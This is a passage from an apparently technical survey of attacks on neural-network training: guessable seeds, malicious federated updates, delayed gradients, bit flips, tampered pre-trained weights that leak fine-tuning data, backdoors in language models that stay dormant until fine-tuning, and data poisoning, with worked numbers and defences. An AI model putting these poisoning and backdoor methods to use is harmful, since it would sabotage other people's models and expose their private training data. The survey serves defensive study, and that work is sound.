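They found that Keras, a popular interface for building networks, uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed, and that PyTorch takes its seed from the system clock on 32-bit Windows. Such seeds are easy to guess. Knowing the seed doesn't change the random choices in training, but it can help with a further attack. As far as they know, none of the frameworks they studied runs a full set of statistical tests on its random number generator.

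Their defence, RNGGuard, first scans the framework's source code for functions that depend on random numbers. It then works in one of two modes while the program runs:

- The static mode replaces insecure calls with safer ones. If a PyTorch function has no generator of its own, for example, RNGGuard supplies one with a seed from the operating system.
- The dynamic mode tests the numbers themselves. It takes samples of 100 and compares their distribution with the expected one, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous values and Pearson's χ² test for discrete ones.

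To test RNGGuard, the group altered PyTorch's initialization to draw weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. The static mode detected the call to the wrong generator, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the wrong distribution.

Neither check should catch Grosse's rearrangement, because it happens after the generator has produced the numbers. Testing the finished matrix as a whole would not catch it either, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how many values lie below each threshold, which does not depend on their order. The weights 2, −1, −2, 1 and −2, −1, 1, 2 therefore get the same result. Testing each row separately would work, for the same reason that checking the row means works.

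A χ² test on how often each example number appears also cannot distinguish an attacker's batch order from a random one, because an epoch that uses every example once contains each number exactly once in any order. RNGGuard could still block an attack that works through PyTorch's own shuffling function, because it can give that function a secure generator. It would not stop a compromised disk or data loader from rearranging the examples later.

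A user who records the seed could make a more reliable check, because the generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed. The user could recompute the starting weights or batch order with a clean copy of the software and compare them, number by number, with those used in training. This detects rearrangement as well as a wrong distribution, provided the seed itself is trustworthy.

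RNGGuard's dynamic mode also slows training and can raise false alarms. On an ordinary training run without privacy protection, one epoch took 15 seconds normally, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For training with added privacy noise, running the tests in parallel and checking only every tenth sequence reduced the time in dynamic mode from 571 seconds to 108, compared with 55 seconds normally. The tests give a warning when a result would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, so a thousand tests on untampered random numbers would produce about ten false alarms.

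### Updates from other participants

In federated learning, a dishonest participant can send the server any weight changes it likes. If each of n equally weighted participants sends a change Δ for every weight, the server calculates

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Suppose nine honest participants send changes for one weight that add up to 0.18, an average of 0.02. A tenth participant sends −0.38, which brings the total to −0.20. The server averages all ten changes and moves the weight by −0.02, in the opposite direction from the honest average. With n participants including the attacker, an attacker who knows the honest total S can make the average equal any value t by sending nt − S. In practice, the attacker would have to estimate S, perhaps from earlier rounds.

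Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme values. The server can use the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed number of the highest and lowest values. Suppose the nine honest changes are −0.04, −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.09, and the trimmed mean leaves out three values at each end.

| Changes the server receives | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
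| Nine honest ones | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Nine honest ones and one of −0.38 | −0.020 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Nine honest ones and three of −0.04 | 0.005 | 0.000 | −0.002 |

Both robust methods handle the extreme update well, but they do worse than the plain average against three attackers who all send −0.04, the lowest honest value. A filter for unusually large changes would accept these updates because an honest participant sent the same number. Robust averaging prevents one participant from taking over the model, but a coordinated group can still slow or stop learning. The attack works best when honest participants send different updates, as they often do when their data differ.

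*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) turns false gradients into poisoned examples with a similar effect. It notes that training cannot diverge as abruptly with Adam as with SGD, because Adam rescales the combined gradient. Rescaling protects against a sudden jump, but it does not correct a gradient that points the wrong way.

### Fast clients and delayed gradients

In asynchronous SGD, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives instead of waiting for all the participants. This saves time but gives fast participants more influence. If one of ten participants sends ten gradients while the others send one each, it provides 10 of the 19 updates. An attacker can gain this influence just by sending gradients faster, without making their values unusually large.

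Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, give less weight to updates from faster participants, and a setting q controls how much less. At q = 1 the method is ordinary asynchronous SGD, and as q grows it approaches a synchronous method with robust averaging. They report that the method resists attacks and can improve results even when all participants are honest.

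An attacker who controls the scheduling of the program's threads can also exploit asynchronous training without sending any false gradients, by holding back a correct gradient until it is out of date. For example, with the loss ½(w − 1)², a thread calculates a gradient of −1 at w = 0. Training then moves w to its best value of 1. If the attacker releases the old gradient at that point, a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 1.1. Releasing ten such gradients moves w to 2, where the loss is as high as at the start.

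Sanchez Vicarte and three co-workers introduced this kind of attack in *Game of Threads* (2020). According to Yuan and colleagues, it can lower a model's accuracy or bias the model towards a chosen class. Like their dropout attack, it suits cases where the victim pays someone else to run the training.

Earlier theory suggests that, for simple models, the damage may be only a delay. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (2018) considers a hostile scheduler with access to the algorithm and all its random choices. It proves that a simple variant of SGD still reaches the solution if the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Under reasonable settings, training slows down by a factor of at most √(τn), where n is the number of threads and τ measures the longest delay. With 16 threads and τ = 100, the slowdown is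 at most a factor of 40.

In the example with ten old gradients, the loss is convex and later updates bring w back to 1, as the theory predicts. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the proof does not rule out lasting harm there. The bound also suggests that the server could defend against the attack by discarding gradients that are too old.

### Hardware faults

A faulty processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. The damage depends on which bit changes and where. Computers often store a weight or gradient in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the number's scale), and 23 for its digits.

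Suppose a weight of 0.50 has a gradient of 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1. If a fault flips the gradient's sign, the weight moves to 0.52 instead of 0.48, and later batches can correct it. If the fault flips the highest bit of the exponent, the gradient becomes about 7 × 10³⁷. With plain SGD, the weight then changes by about 7 × 10³⁶, which makes the network's outputs useless, and the user will notice at once.

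With Adam, the same fault is much less noticeable. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients and divides the weight's steps by the square root of that average. The square of 7 × 10³⁷ is too large for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as infinity. Every later step for this weight is divided by infinity, so the weight never moves again. One frozen weight among millions rarely matters, but a defective chip that repeats the error could freeze many. Gradient clipping, which shrinks gradients above a set size, normally prevents this by reducing the whole update to zero, and the run loses one step.

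Large training runs often keep a copy of the network on each machine, average the gradients and apply the same update to every copy. If a fault changes a stored weight in one copy, the shared updates preserve the difference. That machine then keeps calculating gradients for a slightly different network until someone compares the copies or reloads them.

Most random faults do little harm even in a finished model, where no further training can correct them. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in trained image classifiers. For many architectures, even 100,000 flips did not consistently reduce accuracy.

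Carefully chosen flips can make the same kind of model useless. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 99.8% of its original value. Two flips also reduced the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 78% to 0%. The attacker must be able to write to the stored weights, for example through malicious software or by exploiting electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells. For the basic attack, the attacker doesn't need any data or need to run the model.

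Galil and colleagues flip the signs of large weights in early layers. Flipping the sign of a weight w changes its contribution for an input x from wx to −wx, a difference of 2wx, so flipping larger weights has more effect. Early layers matter because all later layers depend on their outputs. In ShuffleNetV2, a small image classifier, flipping the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the largest one in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

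In convolutional networks, the attack flips at most one weight per filter, because a second flip can partly cancel the first. The group also found that protecting a small fraction of the most vulnerable sign bits makes a model much more resistant.

These attacks do not use SGD. If someone flipped the same bits during training, the loss would probably jump and the resulting gradients would start to repair the damage, though the paper does not test this. However, a finished model is easier to check for tampering. Its weights should never change, so the owner can store a cryptographic checksum and check the weights in memory against it at regular intervals. This does not work during training, because the weights change at every step.

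## Pre-trained weights that spoil later training (2022 to 2026)

A checksum proves that a file hasn't changed since its publisher computed the checksum, but the weights may already have been unsound by then. This matters because many people now start training from weights that a stranger has published. The survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes building on pre-trained models as common practice. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of models on the sharing site Hugging Face at over 500,000 in early 2024, and anyone with an account could add another.

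Downloading is very probably the most common way a stranger gets to choose someone's starting weights, though none of these sources measures how often each route is used. Eve no longer has to tamper with Alice's computer or software library, because Alice finds and downloads the weights herself.

### When the user expects trained weights

Alice could defeat the 2019 rearrangement attack by shuffling her initial weights or drawing new ones, because she only needed random numbers. Pre-trained weights are useful because of their exact values and positions, so shuffling or redrawing them would erase everything the model has learned along with any sabotage.

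The statistical checks also stop working, because trained weights have no expected row means or starting loss to compare with. Some file formats prevent a download from running malicious code, but Wen and colleagues point out that these formats don't protect against harmful values in the weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning is also less likely to erase a bad start, because people use small updates to preserve what the model knows. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their image models with a learning rate of 0.00003. At that rate, the weight decay Liu and colleagues used would shrink a weight by about 0.03% over 20,000 updates, far less than under Liu's own schedule.

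Eve also has new difficulties. Alice can test the model before she uses it and download another if it does badly. She usually replaces the final layer with a randomly initialized one that fits her own classes. Eve doesn't control Alice's data, learning rate or number of updates. Someone is also more likely to notice the attack if Eve changes the model's code as well as its weights.

### The two-level objective

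Eve's problem has two levels because Alice's training takes place inside it. If Eve releases the weights θ₀, Alice's k steps of SGD turn them into θₖ. Eve therefore has to solve

maximize Harm(θₖ) over θ₀, subject to Loss(θ₀) ≤ normal loss + λ

The harm depends on the weights after Alice's training, while the constraint applies to the weights before it. λ is the largest loss of quality that Eve thinks will go unnoticed. Harm can be anything Eve can measure, such as low accuracy on a task or a leak of the training data. Since she doesn't know Alice's batches or settings, she has to average the harm over plausible guesses at both.

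A model with two weights, a and b, shows why testing the released weights isn't enough. The model predicts ab, and Alice trains it to predict 1 with the loss ½(ab − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1. If (a, b) starts at (1, 0), the prediction passes 0.9 after 15 updates. If it starts at (0, 0), the prediction never changes, because each weight's gradient is a multiple of the other weight, and both are 0. The model predicts 0 at both starting points, so Alice can't tell them apart by testing its predictions before training.

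A model that starts at (0.01, 0) also predicts 0. After 20 updates its prediction is still only about 0.001, and Alice might conclude that the model can't learn the task. But the prediction passes 0.9 after 66 updates. The harm Eve does therefore depends on k, and weights that look untrainable in a short test may only be slow to train.

For a real network, Eve would have to simulate Alice's training, measure the harm at the end, and work out how to change θ₀ to increase that harm. The exact calculation involves second derivatives of the loss at every simulated step. A common shortcut assumes that a small change in θ₀ changes θₖ by the same amount. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly.

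### Weights that expose the fine-tuning data

Wen and colleagues study an attack on privacy. The attacker, Eve, already has some records, such as notes about named patients, and wants to know which of them Alice used for fine-tuning. This is called membership inference. It works because a model usually has a lower loss on examples it has trained on, and Eve prepares the weights to make this difference much larger.

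For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Eve trains the weights to minimize

α × (average loss on ordinary examples) − (1 − α) × (average loss on target examples)

The first term keeps the model useful, and the second makes its loss on the target records unusually high. Alice's fine-tuning then lowers the loss on the targets in her data and leaves it high on the rest. This worked poorly for language models, so for those Wen's group changed the minus sign to a plus, which makes the model memorize all the target records before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then reinforces the records Alice has, and the model gradually forgets the others. For both versions, the group guessed what fine-tuning would do instead of simulating Alice's training, and then checked by experiment.

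The table shows the share of Alice's target records that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the records she had not used. The last two columns give test accuracy for image models and loss on unseen text for language models.

| Fine-tuning data | Identified, clean weights | Identified, tampered weights | Final result, clean | Final result, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 96.2% | 95.7% |
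| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet | 18.8% | 50.3% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Wikipedia text with personal records | 4.9% | 87.4% | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Medical notes with invented patients | 2.4% | 93.3% | 1.48 | 1.28 |

The model memorizes particular records more strongly, but it doesn't overfit in the ordinary sense, because accuracy on new images falls by at most one point and the loss on new text doesn't rise. In the Wikipedia experiment, the effect spread to personal records that Eve had not targeted, and the attacker identified 66.4% of them. *Privacy Backdoors* misprints this figure as 0.664%, and the figures beside it have the same error.

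*Forget to Flourish* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, criticizes the language-model version for overfitting the target records whether or not Alice trained on them. This overfitting hurts Eve because it makes the records Alice trained on harder to tell apart from the others. It doesn't mean that the model does worse on ordinary text.

Tampered weights might even do better than clean ones when tested on delivery. Before fine-tuning, the clean medical model had a loss of 5.01 on the hospital notes and the tampered one 1.42, probably because Eve had already trained the tampered model on similar notes. The tampered CLIP model was two points more accurate than the clean one on CIFAR-100.

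Some common ways of fine-tuning reduce the leak. Adding random noise to the model's representation of each word, which works like data augmentation, cut the share of identified records from 87.4% to 72.5%. With LoRA, which freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small set of extra ones, the share fell to 32.6%. A variant that stores the frozen weights as 4-bit numbers lowered it to 4.9%, still above the 1.6% for clean weights fine-tuned the same way. Both LoRA variants had a somewhat higher loss on new text (3.38 and 3.43).

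The other 2024 attack copies whole training examples into the weights. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) build "data traps" out of single neurons. Eve sets a ReLU neuron's weights w and bias b so that very few inputs activate it. When an input x activates it, the gradient is gx for w and g for b, where g is the error signal from later layers. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x.

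Suppose x is (0.2, 0.9), g is 50 and the learning rate is 0.1. SGD changes the weights by (−1, −4.5) and the bias by −5. Eve knows the values she released, so she can subtract them from the final ones and divide the weight changes by the bias change, which gives (0.2, 0.9). The same update lowers the neuron's sum for a later input (0.5, 0.5) by 7.75, so the sum almost certainly stays below zero and the neuron gets no further gradient. Unlike the neurons that Grosse's rearranged weights silenced before they could learn anything, a data trap stores one example before it falls silent.

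The trap closes only if g is positive and large. Feng and Tramèr arrange this by connecting the neuron to the output through a very large weight, which pushes the model towards an arbitrary class. That class is nearly always wrong, and the resulting error closes the trap. If the class is right, the trap opens further and fires again on later inputs.

Feng and Tramèr recovered recognizable photographs from a vision transformer and nearly complete questions from BERT, a language model. After fine-tuning, the tampered vision model reached 83% test accuracy on a set of 101 object classes, and BERT reached 78% on sorting questions into 50 types. They acknowledge that the traps lower accuracy and suggest that an attacker could compensate by releasing a larger model. Accuracy falls partly because the traps take up space. In BERT, for example, only 512 of the 768 numbers that represent each word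 remain for Alice's task.

These results exclude runs in which fine-tuning broke down. A trap that fails to close can produce gradients large enough to permanently damage a transformer's useful weights. This spoils later training, but Feng and Tramèr treat it as a failure of the attack, since Alice would presumably notice and try again with other settings.

In the main version of the attack, Eve has to read Alice's finished weights. For a small network, she could instead recover an image with fewer than 10,000 queries. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that traps in the weights are also poor at capturing rare random strings such as passwords, so it puts its attack in the model's code instead.

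### Weights that resist chosen tasks

Developers can also use the two-level objective to protect a model they plan to publish. In this case, the "harm" is poor performance on a task the developer wants to prevent, and the person fine-tuning the model is the one misusing it. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed this as a last line of defence for open models, since licences and access rules no longer help once the weights are public.

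In one experiment, researchers trained a very small version of BERT to recognize a person's profession from a short biography, while making it hard to fine-tune for recognizing the person's gender. Their method repeatedly simulated fine-tuning on the gender task and changed the starting weights to make the result worse. The researchers then tried to fine-tune the protected model on the gender task, using 50 combinations of settings with up to 1,000 training steps each. The model learned the task about as badly as one that started from random weights.

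Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for this. When Henderson and colleagues removed gender information from the released model without simulating any fine-tuning, the adversary could still train it as easily as before. This is good evidence that the second level of the objective matters. But they tested only one small model and one pair of tasks, and did not check whether the model could still learn other useful tasks.

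Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, carried out a larger test with image classifiers. They started with a network trained on ImageNette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, and tried to stop anyone from fine-tuning it for CIFAR-10. Their method alternates between two kinds of update:

1. It simulates 50 rounds of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size, and changes the released weights so that the simulated models do badly.
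2. It trains on ImageNette as usual, to preserve the original ability.

Maximizing the usual loss in the first kind of update made training unstable. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss's gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p, so the updates grow stronger as the model gets worse. Deng and colleagues replaced the usual loss with losses whose gradient shrinks as the model approaches the intended failure. One of these trains the model to give every class the same probability, and needs images from the blocked task but no labels.

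To test the protected network, they fine-tuned all the weights for 20 epochs, with momentum and slight weight decay, and repeated each run five times. They compared it with the original network, a network trained from scratch, and an earlier method that lowers accuracy on the blocked task but doesn't simulate fine-tuning. The figures are average test accuracy.

| Starting weights | ImageNette, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, before fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
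|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | – | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Original | 99.6% | 9.3% | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| Earlier method | 90.2% | 10.3% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |

All three pre-trained networks did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning, so any difference between them on that dataset could appear only with training. The protected network barely improved with fine-tuning, and the protection lowered its accuracy on ImageNette by 3.4 points. Replacing its final layer with random weights before fine-tuning made no difference, and accuracy after 20 epochs was 13.3%. The method gave similar results on four other architectures and when used to block training on four other datasets.

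Deng and colleagues say they used half of each blocked dataset's training images for the protection and the other half for fine-tuning. But they also report 250 updates per epoch with batches of 200, or 50,000 images, which is the whole CIFAR-10 training set. It is therefore unclear whether the two stages shared images. If they did, the test was easier for the protection than the description suggests.

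The damage looks more like a delay than overfitting or a permanent loss of capacity. When Deng and colleagues extended some of the runs, a few settings eventually reached slightly better accuracy than training from scratch, but took about ten times the effort. The protection therefore removed most of the benefit of pre-training.

Most newer work aims to keep safety-trained language models from learning to answer harmful requests. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen such methods, twelve of them published since 2025, and sorts them by their intended effect on a model fine-tuned for harm. Under "anchoring" the model fails to learn the harmful behaviour, while under "self-destruction" it may learn the behaviour but loses its general abilities and becomes useless. Henderson's group used a form of anchoring, despite the title of their paper.

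*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its method, PATCHER, continues to outperform other defences as the number of harmful training steps grows, though outperforming them doesn't show that its resistance lasts. PATCHER also scored highest on a test of general knowledge after fine-tuning on two ordinary datasets. This matters because a defence that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat the purpose of releasing the weights.

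Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on four language models and found that continued training generally weakened the defences. The model ended up more harmful than at release in all 72 runs, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. In some runs, the model also lost general ability.

### Hidden damage to accuracy

No published work seems to demonstrate weights that pass normal tests and then secretly lower accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Several results come close, but each lacks some part of such an attack.

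SOPHON causes a very large drop in accuracy that is easy to notice, since a user who got 15% on a task where similar models reach 85% would know that something was wrong. The method also needs examples of the task it is meant to block, and Eve may not know what Alice's task is.

In the attack by Wen and colleagues, lower accuracy is a side effect. The largest drop they report came from training only the final layer of the CLIP model on ImageNet, which gave 68.2% accuracy with the tampered weights instead of 71.1%. A loss that small could easily escape notice. The tampered model was already about two points worse before fine-tuning, so most of the damage may have been there from the start.

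*Watch your steps* (2025) is the closest match for the secrecy. It describes language models whose bad behaviour stays dormant until a user fine-tunes them. Harmless public datasets of mathematics, medical questions or computer code can activate it, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the user will choose. The attacker also doesn't have to supply a trigger after fine-tuning, unlike with the backdoors in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), which survive fine-tuning. However, the harm in *Watch your steps* is unwanted behaviour rather than low accuracy.

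Poor fine-tuning can also happen without an attacker. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that very long pre-training can make a model adapt less well. Its theory implies that regularization may not prevent this when the new task differs too much from the original one. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.001% of the pre-training text, rather than editing the weights, to plant a denial-of-service attack that persisted through later training.

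Separate experiments have shown that released weights can block learning and can hide harm until fine-tuning begins. Nothing obvious prevents an attacker from combining the two, but the drop in accuracy would have to be small enough to look natural on a task the attacker has never seen. A user can check for such a drop by fine-tuning the downloaded model on a public dataset with a known typical score for that architecture, or by fine-tuning another publisher's model on their own data and comparing the results.

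## Whether poisoned data can do what changed weights do (2012 to 2026)

Comparing two publishers' models on the same data can expose a fault in one of the models, but not in the data. An attacker who can't change the weights directly may still be able to add or alter training examples, which then change the weights through SGD. How much harm this does compared with bad starting weights depends largely on the shape of the loss.

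### Two optimization problems

Let D be the clean training data, P the poison and θ the weights. An attacker who adds poison has to solve

maximize Harm(θ*) over P, where θ* minimizes the loss on D and P together

An attacker can instead choose the starting weights θ₀, for example by sabotaging pre-trained weights. The attacker picks θ₀ to maximize Harm(θₖ), where θₖ are the weights after k SGD steps on the training set D, without poison. Harm is usually the loss on clean examples outside the training set. Poison changes the training loss that SGD minimizes, so even perfect training gives the wrong weights. Bad starting weights don't change the training loss, so they can only affect which of its minima SGD reaches.

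If the loss has only one minimum, changing the starting weights has no lasting effect. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction, and nine training examples that all have the answer 1. With the loss ½(w − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from 1 by 0.9. Even if w starts at 1,001, it is within a millionth of 1 after 200 steps. If the attacker instead adds a tenth example with the answer −9, the average answer becomes 0, and training ends at 0 wherever w starts.

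The same holds for any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards by at least some fixed amount m in every direction. If two runs use the same batches, the loss on each batch is strongly convex, and the learning rate η is not too large, every update multiplies the distance between their weights by at most 1 − ηm. The loss in the earlier example that ended at (1, 5) was not strongly convex, because it was flat along the second weight. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, so if a linear classifier with an ordinary convex loss is trained with weight decay from any two starting points, the distance between the two runs' weights shrinks at least as fast as weight decay alone would shrink a weight.

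Calculus gives the same contrast. A small change in θ₀ affects θₖ through a product of k factors of the form 1 − ηH, where H is the second derivative of the loss, and for a strongly convex loss this product shrinks towards zero. The effect of a small change in the poison is

change in θ* = −H⁻¹ × change in the gradient

which does not depend on the length of training. In the one-weight example, H is 1. Raising the bad answer by 1 changes the average gradient by −0.1 and moves the solution by 0.1, however long the victim trains.

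Biggio and co-workers used this kind of calculation in 2012 against support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The training objective of these machines is convex and penalizes large weights, so the starting point hardly matters, but a well-placed bad example can move the boundary. Biggio and co-workers differentiated the conditions that hold at the solution to find how the boundary moves with each poison point.

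### Small amounts of poison in neural networks

The formula is harder to use on neural networks because their loss has many minima and training often stops before reaching one exactly. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) instead trains a model for a limited number of steps, then traces the steps backwards to calculate how each poison point affected the result. Reversing the steps avoids storing every intermediate set of weights.

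They first attacked spam filters trained on 100 emails. When poison made up 15% of the data, the error rate rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. The group then added ten poison points, about 1% of the data, to 1,000 handwritten digits. This raised a linear classifier's error rate from 2% to 4.3% but made no significant difference to a convolutional network. Poison built against the linear classifier had no effect on the network. The group presents the digit test as a proof of concept.

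Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) then attacked networks trained on full datasets in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They trained a second network, the poison generator, to turn real training images into poison while keeping their labels. The generator takes one step to increase the victim's loss on held-out images, then the victim takes 20 training steps on clean and poisoned data, and the cycle repeats. The finished poison goes into the training set, and a new victim trains on that set from scratch. The attacker must know the clean training data, the architecture and the training procedure, which is much more than Eve knows in the rearrangement attack.

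Poison equal to 3% of the clean data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%, so 1,050 poison images caused about 550 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images. A convolutional network on MNIST lost only 1.1 points. Mislabelling the same number of images did far less damage, lowering the two networks' accuracy by 0.16 and 0.01 points.

Computing time is a serious obstacle. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours with eight graphics processors. The 2017 method took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, to poison the MNIST network, and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. Lu and colleagues also found that the 2012 and 2017 attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even when the share of poison stayed at 3%. An attack that succeeds on 100 or 1,000 examples therefore may not succeed on 50,000.

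Liu's bad start lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 28.8 points under plain SGD, about five times the drop from 3% poison, but it caused no drop under regularized SGD. The poisoned ResNet-18's clean accuracy was close to that of Liu's network with regularization, which suggests that the poison did its smaller damage despite good training practices. This makes sense because regularization can help SGD leave a bad start but doesn't remove bad examples from the training loss.

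### Altering every training image

An attacker who can alter all the training images has no clean data to compete with. Huang and co-workers studied this case in 2021 under the name "unlearnable examples". The poisoner's optimization problem then becomes

maximize Harm(θ*) over P, where θ* minimizes the loss on P alone

P consists of the original images with their correct labels, but each image has a change too small to be obvious. Usually, someone who publishes photographs makes these changes to prevent others from training a useful model on them.

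A calculation shows how such small changes can matter. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the attacker gives each class its own random pattern of +1s and −1s, and adds 0.03 times that pattern to every image in the class. A classifier can multiply each number in an image by the matching +1 or −1 and add up the results. The pattern contributes 3,072 × 0.03 ≈ 92 to this sum. If the numbers in ordinary images have a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum normally varies by about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14. The pattern therefore shifts the sum by more than six standard deviations, which makes it much easier to use for identifying the class than the shape of the object in the image.

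A network that relies on the patterns can reach high accuracy on its training images and fail on clean images, which lack them. Of the data attacks, this is the closest to the overfitting that Liu found, since in both cases the labels are correct and the training accuracy is high. *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2021) has the same goal and uses a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train, so the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture.

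In this example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be a poor remedy. It would be visible, but it would add only about 5.5 to the variation in the sum and leave the pattern easy to detect. Adversarial training should work better, because it changes each number in the direction that most increases the network's error, and a change of 0.03 in the right direction cancels the pattern exactly. Clean images also help, because the network has to learn something other than the patterns to classify them.

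Lu and colleagues quote the criticism that unlearnable examples give "a false sense of security". The person who publishes a photograph has to choose the alteration once, so anyone who copies the photograph can wait for a better way to counter the alteration.

### Choosing the weights first

When poison does have to compete with clean data, the attacker can calculate how much poison a particular result requires. In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker first picks a set of harmful weights and then looks for data that would make training converge to them. Suya and co-workers took this approach in 2021, but their method retrains the model in every round. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) found a method that needs less computation and used it to test how closely poison can imitate direct changes to the weights.

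Most of the harmful weights came from parameter corruption, a method that Sun and co-workers published in 2020. It overwrites a trained model's weights directly, limiting how far they can move relative to their size. When it moved an MNIST network's weights by half their size, accuracy fell by about 25 points. The 2022 poison had moved the same network's weights by 74% of their size but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. The poison therefore moved the weights far enough to do serious harm, but in a much less harmful direction.

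For training to settle at the target weights, the average gradient there has to be zero. If λ is the share of poison in the mixed data, the condition is

(1 − λ) × clean gradient + λ × poison gradient = 0

Suppose a model has one weight, the clean gradient at the target is 0.2, and no possible poison example has a gradient below −1. To make the average gradient zero at the target, the attacker needs a share λ of poison examples of at least 1/6, which is the solution to (1 − λ) × 0.2 = λ. That is one poison example for every five clean ones. With a share of 10%, the average gradient is at least 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08, and SGD moves the weight away from the target.

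How strongly a poison example can push the weights depends on the loss. In linear regression with squared error, the gradient grows without limit as the example becomes more extreme, so a single example can outweigh any number of clean ones. In logistic regression, the push towards larger weights is limited. Examples that the target weights classify correctly with high confidence give almost no gradient, and examples near the boundary have little effect on the overall size of the weights. The strongest push comes from correctly classified examples in between, and is about 0.28 in the units that Lu and colleagues use. If the clean data pushes the other way with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 poison examples for each clean one.

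A test of the calculated threshold used a toy dataset of 200 points and target weights that misclassify every point. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the poison reached the threshold.

Their attack, gradient canceling, builds poison for larger models from copies of real images. It calculates the clean gradient at the target weights once, then adjusts the copies until their gradients cancel the clean one as nearly as possible. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the victim while doing this. In the table, losses are in percentage points, and the amount of poison is relative to the clean data, so 100% means one poison example for each clean one.

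| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% poison | Gradient canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% | Weights overwritten directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

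With enough poisoned data, the attack lowers accuracy almost as much as overwriting the weights does. For ResNet-18, the calculated threshold is 129%, and at that level accuracy falls by 20.0 points. Most of this drop occurs well below the threshold, because an attacker can lower accuracy substantially without reaching the exact target.

The 3% figures probably overstate what a careful attacker could do. In the MNIST experiments, the poison images had pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple check would reveal. When Lu and colleagues forced the values back into range, the convolutional network's loss of accuracy at 3% poison fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. A defence that removes examples with unusual gradients reduced it further, to 4.4.

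The thresholds are also less certain for neural networks than for logistic regression. The theory proves only a lower bound on the amount of poison an attacker needs, and for the ten-class networks this bound is about a quarter of the threshold used in the experiments. Lu and colleagues chose the higher value because it predicted their results better. A zero gradient at the target also shows only that SGD could stop there, not that it will get there from a random start.

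### Reaching bad weights and staying there

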